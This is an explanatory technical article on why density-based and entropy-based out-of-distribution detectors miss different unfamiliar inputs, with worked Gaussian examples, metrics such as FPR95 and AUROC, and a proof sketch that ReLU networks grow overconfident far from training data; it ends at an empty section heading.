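# Why density-based and entropy-based out-of-distribution detectors fail on different unfamiliar inputs

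## What do density-based and entropy-based detectors measure?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that do not resemble the data a machine-learning model was trained on. The model is usually a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a photograph of an airplane. The classifier's only labels are "cat" and "dog", and both are wrong. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags the airplane, so that a person can look at it or the program can withhold an answer.

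Inputs from the same distribution as the training data, such as similar photographs of cats and dogs, are in-distribution (ID), or familiar. Inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar. For this classifier, a wolf would be a near-OOD input because it closely resembles the training data, and the airplane is a far-OOD input. A cartoon of a cat is also OOD, but "cat" is still the correct label. Researchers call this a covariate shift, while a shift that introduces a new class, such as airplanes, is a semantic shift. Detection benchmarks often use new classes as their OOD inputs.

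In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for a classifier to decline to answer. In ambiguity rejection, the input lies where the classifier cannot separate the classes, typically because they overlap. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike anything in the training set. Density-based detectors measure novelty fairly directly. Entropy-based detectors measure ambiguity, so they detect novel inputs only to the extent that those inputs also look ambiguous to the classifier.

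### From an input to class probabilities

A neural-network classifier turns an input x into class probabilities in two steps. Most of its layers serve to convert x, for instance the pixel values of a photograph, into a shorter list of numbers z. These are the features, the numbers in the last hidden layer. The final layer then computes one raw score per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

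sᵢ = wᵢ · z + bᵢ

The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p(i | x) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here p(i | x) is the predicted probability of class i given the input x, and the sum runs over all classes. If a photograph gets a logit of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05. Logits of 104 and 101 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities of the listed classes add up to one, so the model can't assign any probability to "neither".

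### Entropy and maximum softmax probability

An entropy-based detector uses nothing but these probabilities. Predictive entropy is

H(x) = −Σᵢ p(i | x) log p(i | x)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. With two classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.69, and the photograph above has an entropy of about 0.2. An entropy-based detector flags inputs with high entropy, which occur near a decision boundary, the set of inputs on which two classes get equal probability.

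The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is simpler:

MSP(x) = maxᵢ p(i | x)

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) marks an input as suspicious. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, introduced this score as a baseline and tested it on images, text and speech. Entropy and MSP rank all inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and another has 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175. The first is more suspicious by MSP because its maximum is lower, while the second is more suspicious by entropy (0.89 against 0.67). Such reversals seem to matter little in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested the divergence of the predicted probabilities from equal shares, which is a constant minus the entropy, and its detection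 results correlated highly with those of MSP.

### Density and distance to the training data

A density-based detector estimates the density of the inputs, p(x), and either ignores labels or uses them only to organise the estimate. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it is high where familiar inputs are concentrated and low where they are rare. The detector scores each input by −log p(x), and a high score is suspicious. The logarithm makes very small densities easier to work with and does not change the order of the inputs.

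*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) credits this score to Christopher Bishop. Bishop's 1994 paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, treated novel inputs as an important source of network errors and tested a measure of novelty on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Le Lan and Dinh, in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020), describe using the score to accept every point whose density exceeds a threshold, which might be set so that the accepted region holds 95% of the probability. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) counts Bishop's paper as the earliest likelihood-ratio method for novelty detection, which compares the density of familiar inputs with a density for everything else. If the second density is constant, the ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the first density alone.

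Estimating a density over raw pixels is hard, so many detectors work on the features z and replace density with a distance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. In its squared form this is

M(x) = minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the average feature vector of the training inputs in class i, and the matrix S records how widely, and in which directions, features scatter around their class mean. All classes share one S. The formula measures distance in units of that scatter. Suppose the features of cats vary with a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and, independently, 0.5 in another. An input 2 units from the cat mean in the first direction has a squared distance of 1. An input 2 units away in the second has a squared distance of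 16, and is far more suspicious.

The link to density is exact if the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with scatter S. The log-density of a class at z then equals a constant minus half the squared distance to that class's mean. The assumption is doubtful, because the features of the individual classes in a trained network failed a standard statistical test of it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022).

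Their alternative needs no assumed shape. It takes the features of all training inputs, rescales each feature vector to length one, and measures the distance from a new input to its k-th nearest training input:

rₖ(x) = ‖z* − z₍ₖ₎‖, with z* = z / ‖z‖

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, Sun and colleagues used k = 50. A long distance suggests that the input is unfamiliar because it indicates low density. Density is roughly the number of training points in a region divided by the region's volume, so it is low if a ball around the input has to be large to contain 50 training points. Feature vectors are rescaled because familiar inputs tend to produce longer ones than unfamiliar inputs do, and without rescaling two familiar inputs can lie far apart.

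Li and colleagues describe feature-based scores as measuring whether an input's features lie far from those seen in training, and probability-based scores as measuring whether the model is uncertain which of the familiar labels to assign. A user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution, which neither score measures. For example, a dog of a rare breed may lie in a sparse region of feature space and still be in-distribution.

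### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

A detector flags an input when its unfamiliarity score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose twenty familiar photographs have scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five unfamiliar photographs, all of airplanes, have scores of 10.5, 16.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. With the threshold at 19.2, the detector flags one familiar photograph, which is a false alarm, and accepts the two airplanes with the lowest scores, which are misses. Lowering the threshold to 16.2 reduces the misses to one but increases the false alarms to four.

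FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. In the example, this is the first threshold, and FPR95 is two out of five, or 40%. Setting this threshold requires only ID inputs.

AUROC doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random ID input. Pairing each airplane with each familiar photograph gives 100 pairs. The five airplanes have the higher score in 10, 16, 19, 20 and 20 of their pairs, 85 in total, so AUROC is 85%. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 50% on average.

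AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can do well even when the probabilities it uses are unreasonable. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average top probability of 91%. MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits mostly got even higher top probabilities.

FPR95 and AUROC can also rank detectors differently, so a comparison that reports only one of them may be misleading. Sun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and averaged results over five sets of unfamiliar images. Mahalanobis distance had a better FPR95 than MSP (37.9% against 57.7%) but a worse AUROC (86.5% against 90.9%).

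Papers differ on which class they call positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, call familiar inputs positive, as do Sun and colleagues. A "false positive" is then an unfamiliar input that the detector misses, so the FPR in FPR95 is a miss rate. A reader who takes OOD as the positive class will expect FPR95 to mean the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the example, catching at least 95% of five airplanes means catching all five, which produces ten false alarms out of twenty, or 50% instead of 40%. Lee and colleagues report the complement of the miss rate, the share of OOD inputs caught, so their 90.9% on one pair of datasets corresponds to an FPR95 of 9.1%.

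Swapping the positive class and flipping the sign of the score doesn't change AUROC, but it does change the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), another common measure, which depends on how many examples are positive. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave product reviews to a film-review classifier, they found an AUROC of 95% either way, but an AUPR of 99% with familiar text as positive and 60% with unfamiliar text as positive.

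### Two kinds of uncertainty

Much of the literature explains the two families of detectors using two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the label that more data would not remove, because the input is ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so more data would reduce it. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates both with a classifier of handwritten digits. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 should produce aleatoric uncertainty, and a picture of clothing should produce epistemic uncertainty.

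Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, treat low feature density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and high softmax entropy as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty. They link density to epistemic uncertainty because adding a previously unseen input to the training set raises the density around it. To check this, they trained networks on increasingly large portions of a digit dataset that included deliberately ambiguous digits. Feature density rose as the training set grew, while softmax entropy stayed roughly the same.

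Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) that the division between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model and on what the inputs record. Two classes that overlap when the data hold one measurement may separate when a second is added. Aleatoric uncertainty then falls, but epistemic uncertainty rises because the model needs more data to learn from two measurements than from one.

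A more recent objection concerns the phrase "more data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into the part that more samples from the same source would reduce and the part that only a change of source can remove. The distinction matters for detection because a million more photographs of cats and dogs would teach the classifier almost nothing about airplanes, even though its uncertainty about them is plainly due to missing data.

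### Why neither score determines the other

The independence of the two scores follows from an elementary rule of probability. The joint density of an input and its label splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

Density-based detectors estimate the first factor, the density of the input. Entropy and MSP are computed from the second, the class probabilities at that input. In the cat and dog case, p(x) is p(x, cat) + p(x, dog), and the probability of cat is p(x, cat) divided by p(x).

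If we multiply both joint densities at some input by the same number a, their sum, which is the density, is also multiplied by a. The class probabilities don't change because a cancels in the ratio, so the entropy doesn't change either. The table shows this for a = 0.001, where the last two rows are the first two after multiplication. In this example, the density-based detector flags densities below 0.01, and the entropy-based detector flags entropies above 0.5.

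| Input | p(x, cat) | p(x, dog) | Density p(x) | Probability of cat | Entropy | Density-based | Entropy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.06 | accepts | accepts |
| Ambiguous animal, many like it in training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | accepts | flags |
| Strange object with cat-like traits | 0.000198 | 0.000002 | 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.06 | flags | accepts |
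| Strange object between cat and dog | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.50 | 0.69 | flags | flags |

All four combinations of high and low therefore occur, and they don't require specially chosen numbers. Multiplying any density over the inputs by any rule that assigns class probabilities to each input gives a valid joint distribution, so neither factor constrains the other. On a plane, where one can draw both factors, each detector therefore misses whole regions.

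The same freedom exists inside an ordinary classifier. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, read the exponential of each logit as an unnormalised joint density of input and label. Adding a constant to every logit at an input then multiplies all the joint densities there by one factor, which alters the model's density and leaves the softmax output untouched, just as with the logits of 104 and 101 above. (The energy score, another detector, uses this otherwise idle quantity.) In logarithms, the split reads

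log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

and ordinary classifier training maximises only the second term. Nothing in that objective rewards a correct density.

Fitting a single model to both factors does not remove the difficulty. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that a mixture model, which describes each class by its own distribution of features, may be unable to give the best density and the best class probabilities at once. They also note that where p(x) is zero, the true class probabilities p(y | x) are undefined, because computing them would mean dividing zero by zero. A trained network still outputs probabilities there by extrapolating. They advise checking the density first and, if it is high, using the entropy to distinguish ambiguous inputs from clear ones. If the density is low, the class probabilities are unreliable, whatever their values.

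The algebra does not determine how often each combination occurs in practice. Pearce and colleagues report that softmax confidence alone reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99% in OOD detection across various datasets and network designs. This is well above chance, so trained networks tend to make less confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs, although the factorisation gives no reason to expect this.

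## Which regions does each detector miss when there are two classes on a plane?

On a plane, one can compute a density and a class probability for every point, set a threshold for each detector, and draw the region it accepts. With two Gaussian classes, the formulas are short enough to work through by hand.

### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose half of all familiar inputs belong to a right-hand class centred on (2, 0), and half to a left-hand class centred on (−2, 0). Each class is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so the centres are four standard deviations apart. The classes overlap so little that the best possible classifier, which assigns each input to the nearer centre, is wrong on only 2.3% of inputs.

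Let x₁ be the horizontal coordinate of an input, and let r and l be its distances from the right-hand and left-hand centres. The density is

p(x) = [exp(−r²/2) + exp(−l²/2)] / 4π

Because the classes are equally common, the ratio of their probabilities is the ratio of the two exponentials. The logarithm of this ratio, called the log-odds, is

log [p(right | x) / p(left | x)] = (l² − r²) / 2 = [(x₁ + 2)² − (x₁ − 2)²] / 2 = 4x₁

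The vertical coordinate cancels out of the class probabilities, so moving an input up or down changes its density but not its entropy.

A softmax classifier with logits 2x₁ and −2x₁ outputs exactly these probabilities, and the example assumes that the classifier does so. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) analyses detection scores in the same setting with any number of classes, all equally common and with the same scatter. A softmax classifier can output the exact class probabilities there too.

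For a fair comparison, let each detector falsely flag 5% of familiar inputs. Entropy depends only on how far an input is from the vertical axis, which is the decision boundary. An entropy-based detector therefore flags a vertical strip, and its half-width h has to satisfy

Φ(h − 2) − Φ(−h − 2) = 0.05

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The solution is h ≈ 0.43. At the edges of the strip, the likelier class has a probability of about 0.85. The strip is narrow, but it continues upwards and downwards forever. It also contains about two thirds of the classifier's mistakes, so many of these false alarms would be useful to someone who wants to catch errors.

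The density-based detector has to flag densities below about 0.0052. It accepts two discs of radius 2.3 around the class centres, joined by a neck that extends 1.7 above and below the origin, and flags everything else. With one class, the radius would be √(−2 ln 0.05), or 2.45. It is smaller here because some familiar inputs far from their own centre are close to the other one, where the detector accepts them. This allows more false alarms elsewhere.

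| Input | Density | Probability of right-hand class | Entropy | Density-based | Entropy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.080 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | accepts | accepts |
| (8, 0) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | almost 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | flags | accepts |
| (0, 0) | 0.022 | 0.5 | 0.69 | accepts | flags |
| (0, 6) | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.5 | 0.69 | flags | flags |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.070 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | accepts | accepts |

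The point (2, 0) is the centre of a familiar class, so a detector should accept it. For each of the other four points, suppose that a new class appears after training as a tight cluster around that point, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

### The four outcomes

A new class at (8, 0) is six standard deviations from the nearest familiar centre, so the density-based detector catches it. The entropy-based detector misses it because the classifier is more confident there than on a typical familiar input, with log-odds of 32 compared with 8 at the centre of the right-hand class. To flag (8, 0), an entropy threshold would also have to flag all but about one in a billion familiar inputs. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) shows the same pattern in networks trained on synthetic data, which have large, open-ended regions of low entropy, and explains it with a theorem.

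A new class at (0, 0) is in the gap between the familiar ones. Entropy is at its maximum here, and the strip catches 97% of the new class. The density-based detector catches essentially none of it, because the density at the origin is 27% of its value at a class centre. About a quarter of familiar inputs have a lower density than that, so flagging the origin would give a false-alarm rate of about 25%. Density partly separates this class from the familiar ones (its AUROC is about 75%), but not well enough for a detector that may flag only 5% of familiar inputs.

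Both detectors catch a new class at (0, 6), which is far from the familiar data, but the entropy-based detector catches it only because it happens to lie on the decision boundary. If the class were at (2, 6), it would be almost as far from the data, and the entropy-based detector would miss it.

Both detectors miss a new class at (2, 0.5). It lies almost at the centre of the right-hand class, where the density is higher than at 88% of familiar inputs. The AUROC for density is about 15%, much worse than chance, because a tight cluster near a class centre looks more typical than most members of that class. The AUROC for entropy is about 50%, roughly chance.

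Pearce and colleagues prove more general results about these shapes. For two classes whose weight vectors point in opposite directions, as (2, 0) and (−2, 0) do here, entropy and MSP flag only inputs between two planes parallel to the decision boundary. With more classes, they flag a band along every boundary, and the bands curve where boundaries meet. If each class is Gaussian, a density-based detector flags inputs outside all the ellipsoids around the class means.

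Pearce and colleagues also derive the direction in which each score rises fastest. For density-based scores, it points away from the clusters. For MSP, it is a combination of the classifier's weight vectors, which they call the root cause of MSP's limitations. In the example both weight vectors are horizontal, so moving an input vertically by any distance cannot raise its MSP score.

They note that density usually flags the inputs that softmax confidence flags, but not the other way round. This holds when the classes are well separated and the boundary between them runs through nearly empty space. The origin is an exception because softmax confidence flags it and density does not, so entropy can still add something to a good density estimate.

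### Why a better estimate would not help

The density and the class probabilities in this example come from exact formulas, not estimates, so more training data, a larger network or a better density model couldn't remove any of the misses.

What's missing is information about the unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues point out that by Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are proportional to

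p(x | OOD) / p(x)

and a density-based detector knows only the denominator. At (2, 0.5), the denominator is high, but for the tight new class the numerator is 57 times higher. A detector that knew about this class could flag a disc of radius 0.49 around (2, 0.5). It would catch 95% of the class and falsely flag about 5% of familiar inputs, which is exactly the false-alarm rate at which density and entropy catch nothing there. The new class is easy to tell from the familiar data for anyone who knows where to look.

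Li and colleagues also give a one-dimensional example in which a worse density model is a better detector. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 85.5%. As the mean of the density model moves towards minus infinity, the model fits the familiar data less well, but its AUROC rises towards 92.1%, the best possible value.

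The exact density does worse because it ranks −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar, although only large positive values are likely to be. The badly wrong model ranks larger numbers as more unfamiliar, which works well only because of where the unfamiliar inputs are. If their mean were −2, the same model would have an AUROC of 7.9%, while the exact density would still have 85.5%. A better fit to familiar data therefore need not mean better detection, and no detector can be called best without specifying the unfamiliar inputs.

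### How far apart the classes have to be

The miss at the origin depends on the distance between the classes. Put the centres at (−d, 0) and (d, 0). The density at the origin is then

p(0, 0) = 2 exp(−d²/2) / 4π

If the classes hardly overlap, the density threshold for 5% false alarms is 0.05 / 4π. The origin falls below it when 2 exp(−d²/2) is less than 0.05, which requires d to be at least 2.72. Including the small overlap lowers this to about 2.69. The density detector therefore stops missing the gap when the centres are more than about 5.4 standard deviations apart. In the example, they are only four apart.

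Moving the classes apart also helps the entropy-based detector. Fewer familiar inputs lie near the boundary, so the strip can be wider for the same number of false alarms. When d is 2.7, its half-width is about 1.1, up from 0.43. But the detector still misses an input far out on the right, because the classifier is still confident there.

All this assumes a density model that represents the two classes separately. A single Gaussian fitted to all familiar inputs has its mean at the origin, with a variance of 5 horizontally (1 from the scatter within each class and 4 from the distance between the centres) and 1 vertically. Its density peaks at the origin, at 0.071, which is more than three times the true density there, and is only 0.048 at the class centres. The gap between the classes is therefore the most familiar place on the plane under this model. Increasing the distance between the classes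 doesn't help because the peak stays at the origin, even with d = 10, when there would be practically no familiar inputs near it.

### Two toy datasets with opposite winners

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) built two small datasets on a plane to explain why detector rankings kept changing in their image experiments. They compared MSP, computed from a linear classifier, with the distance from an input to the nearest training point. Both methods classified the held-out familiar inputs with 100% accuracy, so poor classification did not limit either detector.

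Dataset 1 has three round clusters along a diagonal line, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two familiar classes have 100 points each and are centred at (−10, −10) and (−2, −2). The 40 unfamiliar points are centred at (6.5, 6.5). Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 100%, and MSP had an AUROC of 0%.

The geometry is the same as for the point (8, 0) above. A decision boundary halfway between the familiar classes crosses the diagonal at (−6, −6), 5.7 units from each familiar centre and 17.7 units from the unfamiliar one. A linear classifier's logit difference is proportional to the distance from the boundary, so it is about three times as large for the unfamiliar cluster. The classifier is more confident on every unfamiliar point than on any familiar point. Distance separates the two groups perfectly, because the unfamiliar cluster is 12 units from the nearest familiar class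 centre, while familiar points have training points of their own class close by.

An AUROC of 0% means that MSP also separates the two groups perfectly, but it assigns every unfamiliar input higher confidence than every familiar one. Treating high confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity would correct the ranking on this dataset, but it would fail on datasets where unfamiliar inputs receive lower confidence.

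In Dataset 2, the first familiar class consists of nine points evenly spaced on a ring of radius 2.5 around (−5, −5), plus six outliers clustered around (−0.8, −0.8). The second familiar class is a ring of 15 points around (8, 8), also with a radius of 2.5. Ten unfamiliar points surround (0, 0). Half of the familiar points, chosen at random, serve as training data. This time MSP achieved 100% and nearest-neighbour distance achieved 32.5%.

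MSP works because the unfamiliar points lie between the classes. If the decision boundary is midway between the outliers and the nearest part of the second ring, the centre of the unfamiliar cluster is about 3.9 units from the boundary and the closest familiar points are about 5 units from it. The unfamiliar points are not on the boundary, but for a high AUROC they only need to be closer to it than the familiar points are.

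Nearest-neighbour distance fails because the rings have so few points. Neighbours on a ring of radius R with N points are 2R sin(π/N) apart, which gives 1.71 for the first ring and 1.04 for the second. A held-out ring point is at least that far from the nearest training point, and further if its neighbours are held out too. The centre of the unfamiliar cluster is 1.13 from the centre of the outliers. An unfamiliar point is therefore closer to the training data than any held-out point on the first ring and many on the second. Only the held-out outliers, which have other outliers right beside them, are reliably closer to the training data than the unfamiliar points.

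Tajwar and colleagues attribute the failure to the outliers. The failure does require them, since without them the nearest familiar point would be more than 4 units from the origin. But it also requires the rings to be sparse. With 100 points on each ring, neighbours would be 0.16 apart, and the held-out ring points would look far more familiar than the unfamiliar cluster. More data would therefore mostly remove this failure, unlike the miss at the origin in the Gaussian example.

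### How averaging changes the result

On dataset 2, Tajwar and colleagues also computed other scores from the same distances. In one, they averaged the squared distances to each class's training points and took the smaller of the two averages, which raised the AUROC from 32.5% to 100%. Averaging over both classes instead lowered it from 32.5% to 0%.

An identity explains both results. For a class with training points z₁, ..., zₙ and mean m,

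(1/n) Σⱼ ‖x − zⱼ‖² = ‖x − m‖² + v

where v is the average squared distance of the training points from their own mean. Averaging within a class thus replaces the nearest training point with the class mean, plus a constant for the spread of the class. A few outliers shift the mean somewhat, but they no longer make everything near them look familiar.

The 100% result, though, depends partly on which points happened to be in the training half. If we use all 15 points of the first class, its mean is (−3.32, −3.32) and v is about 12.2. The average squared distance is then 34.3 for the centre of the unfamiliar cluster and 35.6 for the outermost point of the ring, which is the wrong order.

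Averaging over both classes measures the distance to the midpoint between the class means, again plus a constant. That midpoint is near (2.3, 2.3), in the empty gap. The unfamiliar cluster is 3.3 units from it, the outliers are 4.4 units away, and all ring points are further. Every unfamiliar point therefore scores as more familiar than every familiar one, and the AUROC is 0%. Fitting a single Gaussian to two classes makes the same mistake.

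Averaging distances within each class creates another blind spot. The centre of the second ring, (8, 8), has no training point within 2.5 units, so nearest-neighbour distance would flag a new class there. But the average squared distance to the ring's training points is 6.25 at the centre and 12.5 on the ring itself, so the averaged score would rank the centre as more familiar than the class's own members.

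### Lines, circles and haystacks

Tyree, Rupp and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of hole directly with their software package, *phepy*, which plots which inputs a detector accepts in three toy problems. In the line problem, two groups of training points lie along a straight line, and points off the line are unfamiliar. In the circle problem, the training points lie along a wavy circle with nothing inside. In the haystack problem, inputs have ten features, of which nine vary and one is constant throughout training, so any input with a different value of that feature is unfamiliar.

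The Mahalanobis distance here uses one Gaussian for all training points, without classes. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the training data, and the local outlier factor estimates the density of training points near an input. A Gaussian process predicts an output along with an uncertainty that grows away from the training data. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses and reconstructs an input, and a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Tyree and colleagues also tried measuring that error by its Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the detectors' AUROC values.

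| Detector | Line | Circle | Haystack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 79.6% | 65.0% | 47.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one Gaussian | 99.9% | 63.7% | 45.5% |
| Local outlier factor | 82.7% | 99.9% | 55.8% |
| Gaussian process | 87.8% | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| Autoencoder | 89.1% | 56.7% | 50.3% |
| Autoencoder, Mahalanobis distance of error | 87.6% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

The Mahalanobis distance is nearly perfect on the line but poor on the circle, because a single Gaussian peaks in the circle's empty middle. The local outlier factor works well on the circle because it uses only nearby training points. In the haystack, both are close to chance. The Mahalanobis distance probably fails there because the constant feature has no variance in the training data, so the matrix S has no inverse. A common workaround is to ignore the direction without variance, but that is the only direction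 that distinguishes the unfamiliar inputs here.

The results on the line depend on whether the gap between the two groups counts as familiar. Tyree and colleagues count the whole line as familiar, including the gap, reasoning that a model may be able to interpolate. This choice favors the Mahalanobis distance, whose density peaks in the gap. It lowers the scores of the local outlier factor and the Gaussian process, which are confident only around the two groups. If a new class appeared in the gap, as at the origin in the Gaussian example, their low confidence there would be correct and the Mahalanobis distance would miss the new class. The training data alone can't determine whether the gap should count as familiar.

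In the June 2026 revision of the paper, Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues varied the width of the autoencoder's narrowest layer. Widening it from the original single unit to two or eight gave much better results on the line and the circle. On the haystack, one unit remained slightly better when the detector used the Mahalanobis distance of the error. The best setting therefore depends on the shape of the familiar data, even for one type of detector. The Gaussian process did well on all three problems, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of training points, so Tyree and colleagues had to fit it to a tenth of the data.

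### Confidence that is correct and still unhelpful

The phepy problems contain no classifier with a predictive entropy. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, come closer to the Gaussian example by training classifiers on two classes with exactly known distributions. Both classes surround the same centre in a plane, but one spreads further out. In two such datasets, nearly all inputs lie within a few dozen units of the centre, while the unfamiliar test points lie either 80 to 120 or 700 to 1,000 units away.

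Four of the six methods are neural networks with additions meant to estimate uncertainty, such as training several networks and comparing their outputs. The measure of uncertainty is the standard deviation of the estimated class probability. For these networks, it was no higher on unfamiliar points than on familiar ones, and was mostly close to zero. The other two methods, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture (a density model that infers its number of components from the data), gave higher uncertainty far from the data, and their class probabilities moved towards 0.5.

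The networks were right to be confident about the labels. In one of the datasets, the exact odds in favour of the wider class at distance R from the centre are exp(R/4)/8, or about 60 million to one at a distance of 80. In the outer part of the familiar data, the networks matched this dataset's exact class probabilities almost perfectly. The two more cautious methods kept their probabilities too close to 0.5, so the caution that helps them detect unfamiliar inputs also made their class probabilities less accurate.

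Grefsrud and colleagues therefore argue for judging two abilities separately: giving accurate probabilities where there are plenty of data, and deliberately biasing them towards 0.5 where there are few. They caution against generalising beyond their three datasets. The cautious methods also had problems. The Gaussian process became less uncertain about unfamiliar points as the training set grew, and the mixture's uncertainty sometimes rose with more data, possibly because of numerical errors at extremely low densities.

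In their third dataset, the two classes have identical distributions. Only the Dirichlet process mixture assigned high uncertainty to unfamiliar points. Predictive entropy could not have detected them even in principle, because the exact class probability is 0.5 everywhere, so the entropy is the same for a typical input as for one a thousand units away.

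## Why does predictive entropy miss unfamiliar inputs?

In the examples on the plane, the class probabilities were exact. A neural network has to estimate them, and its estimates away from the training data depend on how the function it learned happens to extend there. Many networks become very confident there, so some unfamiliar inputs get low entropy. Others get high entropy, but a detector can still miss them because ambiguous familiar inputs also have high entropy, and the threshold has to be high to avoid flagging those.

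### Why confidence grows with distance

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large family of ReLU networks assign a probability close to 1 to a single class far from the training data, in almost every direction. Each hidden unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof also covers networks with convolutional, residual and pooling layers, which were standard for image classification at the time.

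The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise affine. Suppose we know which hidden units are on (have a positive sum) for some input. The units that are off contribute nothing, and the others are just weighted sums, so the whole network reduces to one weighted sum per class:

sᵢ(x) = vᵢ · x + aᵢ

The same formula holds for every input that switches on the same units. These inputs form a region with flat sides. The region is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ such regions.

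Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves αx away from the origin along a ray. Each region is convex, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

sₖ(αx) − sⱼ(αx) = α (vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

If k is the class with the largest vₖ · x, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. The probability of class k is

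p(k | αx) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp[−(sₖ(αx) − sⱼ(αx))])

where the sum runs over the other classes. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the probability tends to 1 and the entropy tends to 0.

Even a network with one input and two hidden units can become more confident as inputs move away from its training data. Let the units be h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 2), and let the logits be 2h₁ − 1.5h₂ for class A and 1 for class B. The logit gap is 2x − 1 between 0 and 2, and 0.5x + 2 for every x above 2. At x = 10, the gap is 7 and the probability of A is 99.9%. At x = 20, the gap is 12 and the probability is 99.9994%, even if all the training data were between 0 and 2.

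Below zero, both units are off and the gap is −1, so class B has a 73% probability no matter how far away the input is. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that no two classes have the same weights vᵢ within a region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition, unless its output is constant.

The theorem holds for "almost" every direction, not all of them, because two classes can tie for the largest vₖ · x. In the Gaussian example, this happens straight up and straight down, along the decision boundary. These directions hardly matter far from the origin, because the strip that entropy flags covers about 5% of a circle of radius 6 around the origin but only 0.3% of a circle of radius 100.

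### Why temperature scaling does not help

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfident classifiers, divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax. This makes every gap between logits T times smaller, but the gaps still grow in proportion to α, so the confidence still tends to 1. With T = 1000, the small network above reaches a probability of 99.9% at about x = 14,000 instead of x = 10.

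With two classes, temperature scaling shrinks every gap between logits by the same factor, so the order of the inputs by entropy doesn't change, and AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. Liang and colleagues combine a temperature with a small change to each input, but Hein and colleagues point out that this change moves the input towards higher confidence. Rejecting inputs on which the classifier has low confidence doesn't help either, because its confidence on these unfamiliar inputs is high.

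### Networks that become uncertain far away

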